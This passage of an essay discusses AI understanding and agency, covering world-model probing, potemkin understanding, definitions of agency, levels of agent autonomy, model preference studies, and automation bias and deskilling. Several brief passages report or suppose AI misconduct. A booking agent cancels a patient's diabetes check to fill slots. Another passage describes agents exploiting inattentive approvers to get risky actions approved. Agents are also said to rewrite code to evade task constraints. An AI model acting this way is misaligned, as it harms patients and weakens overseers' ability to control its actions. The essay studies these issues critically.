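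After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. To test whether the model had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy made illegal top predictions 0.02 per cent of the time.

To find out how the model did this, they used a probe, which is a second, much smaller network. The probe received only the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and learned to predict from them whether each square was black, white or empty. At best, it got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26 per cent wrong on an untrained model, so training had put information about the board into the activations.

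The model might still have represented the board without using it to predict moves. To test this, the researchers altered the activations partway through the model's processing until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, then checked which moves the model predicted. Suppose black has a disc on C3, white has one on D3, and E3 is empty. Black can play E3 because that traps the white disc. If D3 is changed to black, E3 no longer traps anything along that row, and the move becomes illegal unless it traps a disc in another direction. The list of moves the model was given hasn't changed, so the model should still predict E3 if it uses only the list, but should stop if it uses its internal board.

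The model's predictions followed the altered internal board. In 1,000 test positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed on the altered board. Its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, which the model could not have seen in training, and the average was 0.06.

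Li and colleagues needed a probe with some computing power of its own, since the simplest kind was wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. This weakened their evidence, because the probe may have been computing part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model records discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. With those labels the simplest probe was right about 99.6 per cent of squares, and the researchers could change how the model recorded a disc by adding one set of numbers to the activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found similar internal boards in all of them.

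This is strong evidence against the idea that predicting the next token can only produce a more elaborate table. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than it first appears, because an Othello board consists only of the results of moves. Anyone who has the moves and the rules can work out the complete state of the board. Nobody can recover a bear from sentences about bears in the same way.

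Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the state of the board. They suggest that simpler methods are enough once few squares are empty. Changing the model's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use both the internal board and simpler methods.

### Finding the principle

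Beckmann and Queloz's third tier of understanding is a grasp of the principle that connects many facts. Their example is another experiment by Neel Nanda and others, on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 makes 126, which wraps around to 13. The researchers trained a very small model on part of the addition table and tested it on the rest.

The model soon got every training example right and nearly all the others wrong, which is what memorising looks like. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its score on the unseen examples shot up to nearly 100 per cent. When the researchers took the network apart, they found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle. It added the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

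$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

To answer $a + b$, the model gives each candidate $c$ a score of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ sets how fast the numbers go round the circle. For 55 + 71 the correct answer, 13, scores 1. With $k = 1$, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. With $k = 40$, say, 14 scores −0.61, but now 30 scores 0.994. Adding the two scores leaves 13 clearly ahead of both. The real model combined five such circles.

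The general method was not in the training data, and nobody programmed it. It appeared only when training also penalised large weights, which pushed the model towards compact solutions. The researchers showed that the model held both the memorised answers and the general method for a while, and that its score rose sharply as training removed the memorised answers.

Researchers have also found trigonometric methods of this kind in full-sized language models, alongside many other methods. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is about 92, while others calculate that its last two digits are 95 and its last digit is 5. The model combines these results to get 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this mixture a "motley mix" and consider it the main difference between these systems and people. Good methods, memorised answers and crude shortcuts all run at once, and the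 others can override the good methods. For instance, researchers found a mechanism that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's subject matter interfere with it. Models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are silly.

Beckmann and Queloz also argued that models are much better at using principles from training than at finding new ones on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. That evidence has dated quickly. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this model had solved 97.5 per cent of the original version. But a high score doesn't show which mechanisms produced it. If those mechanisms are as varied as Beckmann and Queloz say, a system could do very well on a test and still fail badly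 on similar tasks.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for failures of this sort in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argued that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, consistent ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake.

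Their definition makes this precise. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks each possible example as right or wrong, and $f^*$ is the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that any human interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ must be $f^*$. A model has potemkin understanding if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

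The model passes the test that would prove understanding in a person but still gets the concept wrong. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model defined every concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples of the concept, produce one under certain constraints and edit one. GPT-4o, for example, clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

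The models' failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the first rate so that guessing would score 1. Since guessing is wrong half the time, 0.55 means that the models were wrong in roughly 28 per cent of cases. The other two rates are closer to the actual proportion of failures. Claude 3.5 was the best at producing examples, with a failure rate of 0.23.

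One weakness of the conclusion is that the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. They judged from examples that nobody who understood the concept would make these mistakes, but some students can recite a definition and can't use it. The researchers partly dealt with this by counting a concept as understood only if the model also got several applications right, and found that this made its later answers only modestly more reliable. The models are also about two years old, which is a long time in this field, so the exact rates are of little use for judging current systems. In a separate test of whether models agree with their own earlier answers, the newer "reasoning" models in the study were already far more consistent. On an inconsistency scale where 1 is no better than chance, o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64.

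Keyon Vafa and other colleagues found a different kind of gap in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the orbits of planets and got very accurate predictions of where a planet would go next. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too, but it was Isaac Newton who found the law behind them, that the force between two bodies is proportional to their masses and falls with the square of the distance:

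$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

To test whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers gave it a little information about a new task and looked at how it filled in the rest. A model that had learned the law should extrapolate in line with the forces. This one didn't, and the formula they found to fit its predicted forces made no physical sense. The result matters beyond physics because models that did better on such tests also did better when the researchers trained them further on new tasks that depended on the same underlying laws.

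It isn't clear why the orbit model failed where the clock model succeeded. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that the orbit model was about the size of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, and that it failed even with 20 billion tokens of training data. But the Othello and clock models were small too. A plausible reason is that a planet's next position follows smoothly from its last few, so a model can predict it well without representing force, whereas it is hard to tell which Othello moves are legal without keeping track of the board. If so, models learn the underlying structure when prediction or the training method requires it, and otherwise learn something simpler. A current language model can recite Newton's law, but given the potemkin experiment, that is weak evidence that it understands the law.

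### Which sense the risks depend on

The argument from capability depends only on functional understanding, so it would hold even if Searle and the Pope were both right. The Othello model gave correct moves even on boards that can't occur in a game. If a system kept a record of what its user believes or fears, as the Othello model did of the board, it could use that record to steer the user.

The motley mix makes functional understanding uneven, so such dangers are harder to assess. A tester who sees a model fail at a rhyme scheme can't conclude that it would also fail at a cyberattack. Success at one task also doesn't show that a system could carry out a long plan, which may require understanding in many areas at once.

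The argument from incapacity has two versions, and progress in AI affects them differently. In one version, the systems lack functional understanding in places where people assume they have it. This version is the more worrying one for hospitals today. Companies use medical exams, among other tests, to show what their models can do, but if Mancoridis and colleagues are right, a pass is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a doctor. An examiner knows roughly what mistakes a doctor who has passed might still make, but doesn't know this for a model. This may well be a distinct risk, since a human doctor wouldn't pose it in the same form and programs with written rules don't take the exam. The risk should shrink as models improve and testers learn where to look, though the remaining errors could become harder to spot.

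In the other version, the systems lack full understanding. Better scores don't answer this objection, because Smith's complaint would apply just as much to a system that never made a mistake. But the missing part may make no difference to anyone. If the inhaler message reaches a doctor in time, the patient is no worse off because the software didn't care.

Smith's defenders need a case where functional understanding isn't enough and caring would have helped. The agent that cancels a stranger's diabetes check to free a slot may be one, since a receptionist who cared about patients would have hesitated. But a model may represent that the practice would object and still cancel the check because its training rewarded filled slots. In that case the fault is in the system's goal, and more understanding wouldn't fix it. People can also know exactly what is at stake for someone else and not care,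 so a lack of concern can't by itself distinguish the machine from the official it replaces.

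## Whether AI systems decide

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that played the part of a psychotherapist in a first interview. He thought it solved a small problem, but Angus (1979) recounts in *Wisdom and Machines* how other people took it for a general solution to getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum thought a general solution was impossible because everyday talk depends so heavily on context. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he asks which tasks people should keep for themselves, however good machines get.

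### Deciding and choosing

According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a computation that somebody can eventually program, from choosing, which comes from judgment and includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. A program could decide which of two patients gets the last appointment of the day by comparing their scores. A doctor choosing between them might notice that one is frightened and lives alone, and give that some weight without being able to say how much.

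This distinction is harder to draw than it was in 1976 because machines now learn their behaviour. A trained classifier, like a doctor, gives weight to things that nobody could have written into a rule, so a doctor's inability to state her rule no longer distinguishes her from the machine. The remaining part of Weizenbaum's "choosing" is close to judgment, which includes responsibility for the outcome.

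He didn't claim that AI was impossible. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) says he was even willing to think of a sufficiently advanced computer as a kind of animal. But he insisted that "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans." A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples.

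One of his reasons was that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom. Another was that nobody can fully understand a large program. The St Andrews slide illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone might know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move. He also attacked what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, the habit of treating every question as one about the best means to an end. Another slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retells his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed scattering landmines widely instead.

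The argument about understanding holds up best, since it applies more strongly to a system whose rules nobody wrote. The argument about compassion depends on the word "always", and evidence from present machines can't support a claim about all future ones. The scientists in the landmine story replaced a moral choice with a technical one without using a computer. Weizenbaum may have accepted that computers aren't necessary for this. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) quotes his minimal rule for computer scientists, "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do", in which he objects to the task rather than the machine.

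### Tests of agency

Weizenbaum granted that computers decide. Many of Harari's critics disagree, because they think that only an agent can decide and that no machine is an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a long-standing philosophical view that an agent must act intentionally, based on mental states such as beliefs and desires. It is very hard to check whether a machine has those states, so other definitions of an agent rely on what the system does.

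The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the most permissive of these. Something counts as an agent if we can predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals, which Dennett called taking the "intentional stance" towards it. A chess player takes this stance when she predicts a computer's move by asking which move would be best for it, because working through its code would take her years. An AI agent that books appointments passes easily, because we can predict most of what it does by assuming that it wants to fill the morning slots. But the stance also works a little on a thermostat, so passing this test doesn't show that AI systems have moved beyond what thermostats do.

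*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it perfectly, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on its chosen side only with probability $p$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

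$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, that comes to 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. With $p = 0.25$ the figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left to end up on the right. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done just as well before the change, but it would keep turning right afterwards. So the test is to change how actions lead to results, let the system find out, and see whether it behaves differently.

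A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler on the same switch, it would still turn the switch on when the room was cold and leave it on as the room got colder. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test.

The next case is a controller trained with rewards, earning points for every minute it kept the room at 20 degrees. Once the designers stop the training and install it, it will usually do no better with the cooler than the thermostat did. If they train it again with the cooler in place, it will learn the opposite habit. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the finished controller, in general, isn't. The designers start the training, but it does the adapting for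 them, so nobody has to work out what the new habit should be.

Their paper predates the current kind of AI agent, but the test also applies to it. Suppose an update to a doctors' calendar software accidentally swaps the commands for booking and cancelling. An ordinary script would keep deleting appointments all night. An agent built on a language model might check the calendar after its first command, see that an appointment had disappeared, and try the other command or stop and leave a note. Its parameters are as frozen as the controller's, but it can use the new text it has read to change course.

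Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when somebody tells them how the consequences of their actions have changed, and somebody can tell a language model in the same way. A strict critic could object that the agent still fails, because its policy is a fixed rule from situations to actions and only the situation is new, but by that standard a receptionist would also fail on any day when all she learned was that the buttons had swapped. However, if nothing in the calendar shows that anything is wrong, the agent will delete appointments all night, as the script would, and unless it keeps notes it may have to discover the swap again the next evening. Experiments would have to establish how reliably a given model notices such things.

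In this third case, the system does some of the adapting after it is deployed. Ordinary software seldom adapts to cases its programmers didn't foresee.

A system can pass the test without picking its own goals. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) separates systems that only pursue goals set by somebody (or by evolution) from systems that can also develop further goals of their own. A capuchin monkey starts with the goal of finding food, and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. The booking agent does something similar when it cancels a diabetes check to free a slot. Nobody gave it the aim of freeing a slot, though that aim serves one that somebody did give it. Harari's knife, which chooses between cutting salad and committing murder, would need much more than this.

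The philosopher Leonard Dung describes an "agency profile" instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* lists its five dimensions as goal-directedness, autonomy (working without outside intervention), efficacy, planning and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons). A present agent scores unevenly on these. The booking agent is plainly goal-directed and can plan a chain of steps. Its efficacy depends on its permissions, so if the practice lets it read the calendar but not change it, its efficacy drops sharply while its planning stays the same. The philosophers still disagree about intentionality, because only some of them tie acting for reasons to mental states.

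*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) had already proposed a graded list of this kind, which included "underspecification", the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Present agents have moved further from written rules on this dimension than on any other, and it is also the one that matters most for deciding. A thermostat switches on or off, but its designer settled in advance which it would do at every temperature. In the case of the diabetes check, nobody at the practice or the software company chose to cancel it.

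### Five levels of independence

An AI system may be capable of making decisions but not be permitted to. Feng and colleagues describe five levels of machine independence, each defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At each level, they give a single agent, with the same model and tools, the same request to help someone understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

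At the lowest level, the user is an operator. She plans the research and looks for reports, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when she asks. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's draft plan, assigns it the reading, does the data analysis herself and can take over its work at any time. As a consultant, she advises the agent while it runs the project. It asks her, for example, which areas of the literature to explore. She can pause it or request changes, but she can no longer take over.

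The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck or needs a password or her approval. The agent picks the datasets and the format of the report, then prompts her to confirm the format. An observer gets a finished report with code and charts. She can read a log of what the agent did, but her only control is an emergency off switch.

Only the design changes between levels, so developers choose how independent an agent is. This seriously undermines the idea that machines take decisions away from people without anyone choosing it. When a company sells an agent that works overnight with nobody watching, people at the company chose that level of independence and could have chosen another.

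The levels describe the design, however, and people may not behave as the design intends. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and rubber-stamp requests, and that an agent with aims contrary to the user's might exploit this to get risky actions approved. They also compare two agents that try to earn money, one that can do it alone and one that needs a person to click "approve". A safety test that counts only what an agent does alone would rate the second as safer, but if a click is all the second agent needs, the risks are similar. Agents also do not always stay within the limits people set. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality* mentions cases in which agents rewrote code to get around constraints on their task.

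Even the top level concerns only one kind of independence. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats self-direction as including both freedom from outside control and generating one's own goals and means. An agent whose user only observes is almost completely free from control while it works, and it finds its own means, but it is still writing the report the user wanted. An agent at a lower level could in principle have worse goals but fewer chances to act on them.

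### Whether models have stable preferences

If AI systems made decisions based on their own goals, they would presumably prefer some outcomes to others consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it preferred, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

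From the answers they worked out how strongly each model seemed to value each outcome. Their method treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with an average $m$ and a variance $v$. The chance that the model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 depends on the gap between the averages, measured against the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

The standard bell curve then converts $z$ into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, $z$ is 0.6 and the model should pick outcome 1 about 73 per cent of the time. If no set of values fits the answers well, the model has no coherent preferences for the method to find.

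The fit and other signs of consistency improved as the models got larger. A model's choices are inconsistent if it picks the parrot over a holiday, the holiday over a bicycle and the bicycle over the parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the values from the models' internal activations with a simple probe, much as other researchers had read off the Othello board.

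To test whether the preferences guided more than choices between A and B, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option their preferences ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but it leaves a lot of answers unexplained by the preferences.

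Mazeika and colleagues calculated how GPT-4o would trade some outcomes for others. The results that got the most attention were that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers took this as evidence of deeply ingrained biases.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the format was responsible, since it gave the model no way to rate the lives as equal. They had GPT-4o compare pairs from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to lean one way or the other, the ranking of countries reappeared. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

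Khan and colleagues found the same fragility when they asked five models to rate pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as a more individualist and a more collectivist version. The ratings shifted when the model had to give its reasons first and, on some dimensions, when the instructions called it a career coach instead of a hiring manager. In a separate opinion survey, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries.

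GPT-4o may have a preference even when it answers "no preference". Someone who says she doesn't mind but takes tea every time a waiter makes her choose probably likes tea slightly better. Mazeika and colleagues expected something like this, noting that the model may deny favouring one country when asked directly. Developers also train models to give inoffensive answers, such as "all lives are equal". But a slight preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose is much less alarming than trading ten lives for one, and a model that always avoids the trade when it can isn't acting on that exchange rate.

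The retest covered one finding with one model, and did not test the results on circular preferences or paintings. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may be stable in narrow circumstances. People's answers also change with the wording of a question, as decades of psychology research have shown. So it seems that large models answer consistently within a fixed format, but that results from one format can't safely be assumed to hold in another. Both studies used models that are now about two years old, and newer ones could be more or less consistent.

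The more frightening versions of the argument from capability assume that models carry goals of their own from one situation to the next, and the instability weakens the case that present models do. But the instability can itself harm people. If an employer lets a model sort cover letters, an applicant may lose an interview because somebody reworded the model's job title, and neither she nor the employer would know.

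### Agent or tool

In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, replied directly to Harari's statement that AI is an agent and not a tool. She thinks the public debate treats AI as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and that only "tool" is right. She defines agency as acting with forethought and intention, regulating one's own conduct and reflecting on it, and she thinks machines can't currently do these things. She objects even to "collaborator", the word Feng and colleagues use for their second level, because she thinks collaboration needs partners of similar status.

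Parts of that definition now fit machines better than Margaryan allows. An agent that drafts a plan, notices that a command failed and tries another shows at least a working version of forethought and self-regulation. She can answer that the agent intends none of this. That may be true, but the effect on the patient whose appointment disappeared is the same whether or not the agent intended it.

Near the end, she concedes that if AI is a tool, people must still take care not to become too dependent on it, or on the logic built into it, because this may reduce their autonomy. She also recalls that the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals while computers did the routine work, admitted that people might remain involved mainly to serve the machines. So calling AI a tool that "should remain firmly under human control" states an aim that people can fail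 to achieve, as Feng and colleagues' inattentive approver shows.

Dominik Schlienger, a researcher at the University of the Arts Helsinki, calls autonomous AI a fallacy. In *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, he says that "the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand" and that the harms come from sloppy human thinking. He argues that people wrote the code and that code, like language, has meaning only as part of human practice. He therefore considers blaming the machine a "cop-out from collective responsibility" that is convenient for whoever profits from it.

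The point about convenience is a good one even without the rest of the argument. A company whose agent cancels the wrong appointments would much rather say that the AI decided. But the claim about code runs into the same difficulty Arthur Samuel had, because people write the training program and not the billions of numbers it produces. It is also odd to call a mistake sloppy thinking if nobody had the thought. Any carelessness was in switching the agent on without checking what it might do.

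Some of this disagreement is about where to draw the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues admit that their test gives different answers depending on which parts of the world the modeller includes. Someone who includes only the software finds an agent that adapted by itself when the calendar changed. If the system is the whole company, including its engineers and managers, the software looks like one component of something people run. Both descriptions can be accurate, but Schlienger's is better for working out who should pay for the damage, while Harari's is better for predicting what the software will do when no one is supervising it.

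The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a position between Harari's and Margaryan's. He describes AI as agency without intelligence, because engineers have learned to build systems that do not need intelligence to act successfully. This fits the criteria for agency that he and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004, which *Agentic AI, Medical Morality* lists as interactivity, autonomy and the ability to adapt by learning. None of these criteria requires a mind, so Floridi can agree with Harari that AI is a new kind of agent and with Margaryan that it has no mind.

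The "without intelligence" half of his claim is the doubtful one. If intelligence includes functional understanding, the experiments on internal boards and clock arithmetic are evidence against him, since those systems succeeded by modelling the structure of their task. If it means full understanding, he may well be right, but he then needs to explain what difference the missing part makes to how the systems act.

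Defenders of the tool view can no longer claim that someone chose each thing an AI agent does, but they can still claim that people are responsible for the results, just as an employer is responsible for choices that employees make without asking. Harari's knife comparison also goes too far. The evidence supports the claim that machines select means, and even intermediate aims, that nobody foresaw, but it is much weaker for the claim that they have settled purposes of their own. How often an agent gets to decide anything still depends heavily on the people who build it, buy it and set its permissions.

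## What people lose when machines make their decisions

Delegating decisions to machines can reduce people's autonomy in two ways. They may stop exercising judgment because a system does it for them, or they may have to live with a decision that no person made. A doctor who approves four hundred of a system's suggestions a day without opening a file has stopped using her judgment, although nobody took it away from her. Her patients haven't delegated anything, and may not know that the software exists. Researchers have used experiments and hospital records to study the effects on people like the doctor. The patients' position has mostly been a matter for courts and lawmakers.

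### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, and to overlook problems the system hasn't flagged. Psychologists were already writing about it in the 1990s, mostly in relation to cockpit instruments. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people treat a chatbot by giving 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

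About a third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People who had the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent of the puzzles it was right about and 31.5 per cent of those it was wrong about.

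Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender": people adopt the machine's judgment as their own instead of using it to help them form one. The figure of 80 per cent overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. If people who ignored the chatbot did about as well as people working alone, those who consulted it when it was wrong solved about 19 per cent of the puzzles instead of 46. In roughly one case in four, then, a wrong answer from the chatbot led someone to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved.

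The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet the people who had it still did slightly better overall, at about 51 per cent. If $p$ is the share of puzzles the chatbot gets right, and people use it in the same way whatever $p$ is, they break even when

$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1-p) = 45.8$$

which gives $p = 0.36$. Any chatbot that was right more often than that would have raised their scores. Shaw and Nave accept the general point. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) quotes them as writing that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", since a system that is better than its users could plausibly improve their results.

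Their finding about confidence is more worrying for autonomy, because people who don't realise they have stopped checking the chatbot's answers have no reason to start again. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people working alone, and the rating didn't fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 67 per cent of the chatbot's right answers and 72 per cent of its wrong ones, so they showed no sign that they could tell right answers from wrong. In a third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right, but people still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. The experiments didn't include a group that got the same wrong answers from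 a confident human adviser, so they show that people follow a chatbot too readily, but not that they follow it more readily than they would a person.

### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

People who keep handing over a task may also get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided.

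In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture.

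One of the study's figures makes this more plausible. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Yet across 20 randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials overstated AI's benefit, because using AI had already made the doctors who worked without it in the trials worse at detection. But fewer adenomas among the new patients would explain the low figure just as well.

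Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they lost attention more than ability, and the loss is presumably easier to reverse.

Beginners are more exposed, because they may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment, run for the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use Trio, a Python library new to them. The half who had an AI assistant scored around 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with about 65 per cent for the others, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Engineer's Codex gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation ($p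 = 0.01$). The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. The score gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to catch an AI's mistakes.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that programmers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. Anthropic also found that the programmers who learned most had asked for explanations or follow-up detail. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more able or curious ones may have asked better questions.

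Later work has found a similar effect, though not for everyone. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had reached the main international contests. Among newer users who reached the university contest, a shift towards AI use was even associated with better performance without AI. The paper's explanation is that some people add AI to their practice while others replace practice with it, and that the second group tends not to qualify.

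None of this proves that AI is eroding learning across society, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explicitly makes no such claim. Experiments can measure what a small group has learned, while records of AI use cover far more people but don't show whether they learned anything.

### Two points short

The programmers at least chose to use the assistant. Suppose a woman who wants to open a shop applies to her bank for a loan. The bank buys a credit score for each applicant from an outside company, and its cut-off is 600. At 600, the odds that an applicant will repay are 19 to 1, which is a 5.0 per cent chance of default. Every 20 points doubles the odds. Her score is 598, so her odds are

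$$19 \times 2^{-2/20} \approx 17.7$$

or a 5.3 per cent chance of default. Out of 1,000 applicants with her score, about 53 would default, compared with 50 out of 1,000 at the cut-off. The clerk always follows the score and refuses all 1,000, including some 947 who would have repaid.

A bank has to set a cutoff, and some applicants will always fall just below it. But this clerk never asks about the two late payments on the woman's record. A clerk who treated her score of 598 as a close call could ask, and learn that she was in hospital at the time.

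It is hard to say who refused her the loan. The clerk read out a result. A manager at head office set the cut-off at 600 without having heard of her. The scoring company produced her score, but it doesn't lend money and may not know the bank's cut-off.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the lender wouldn't know how the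 score was calculated.

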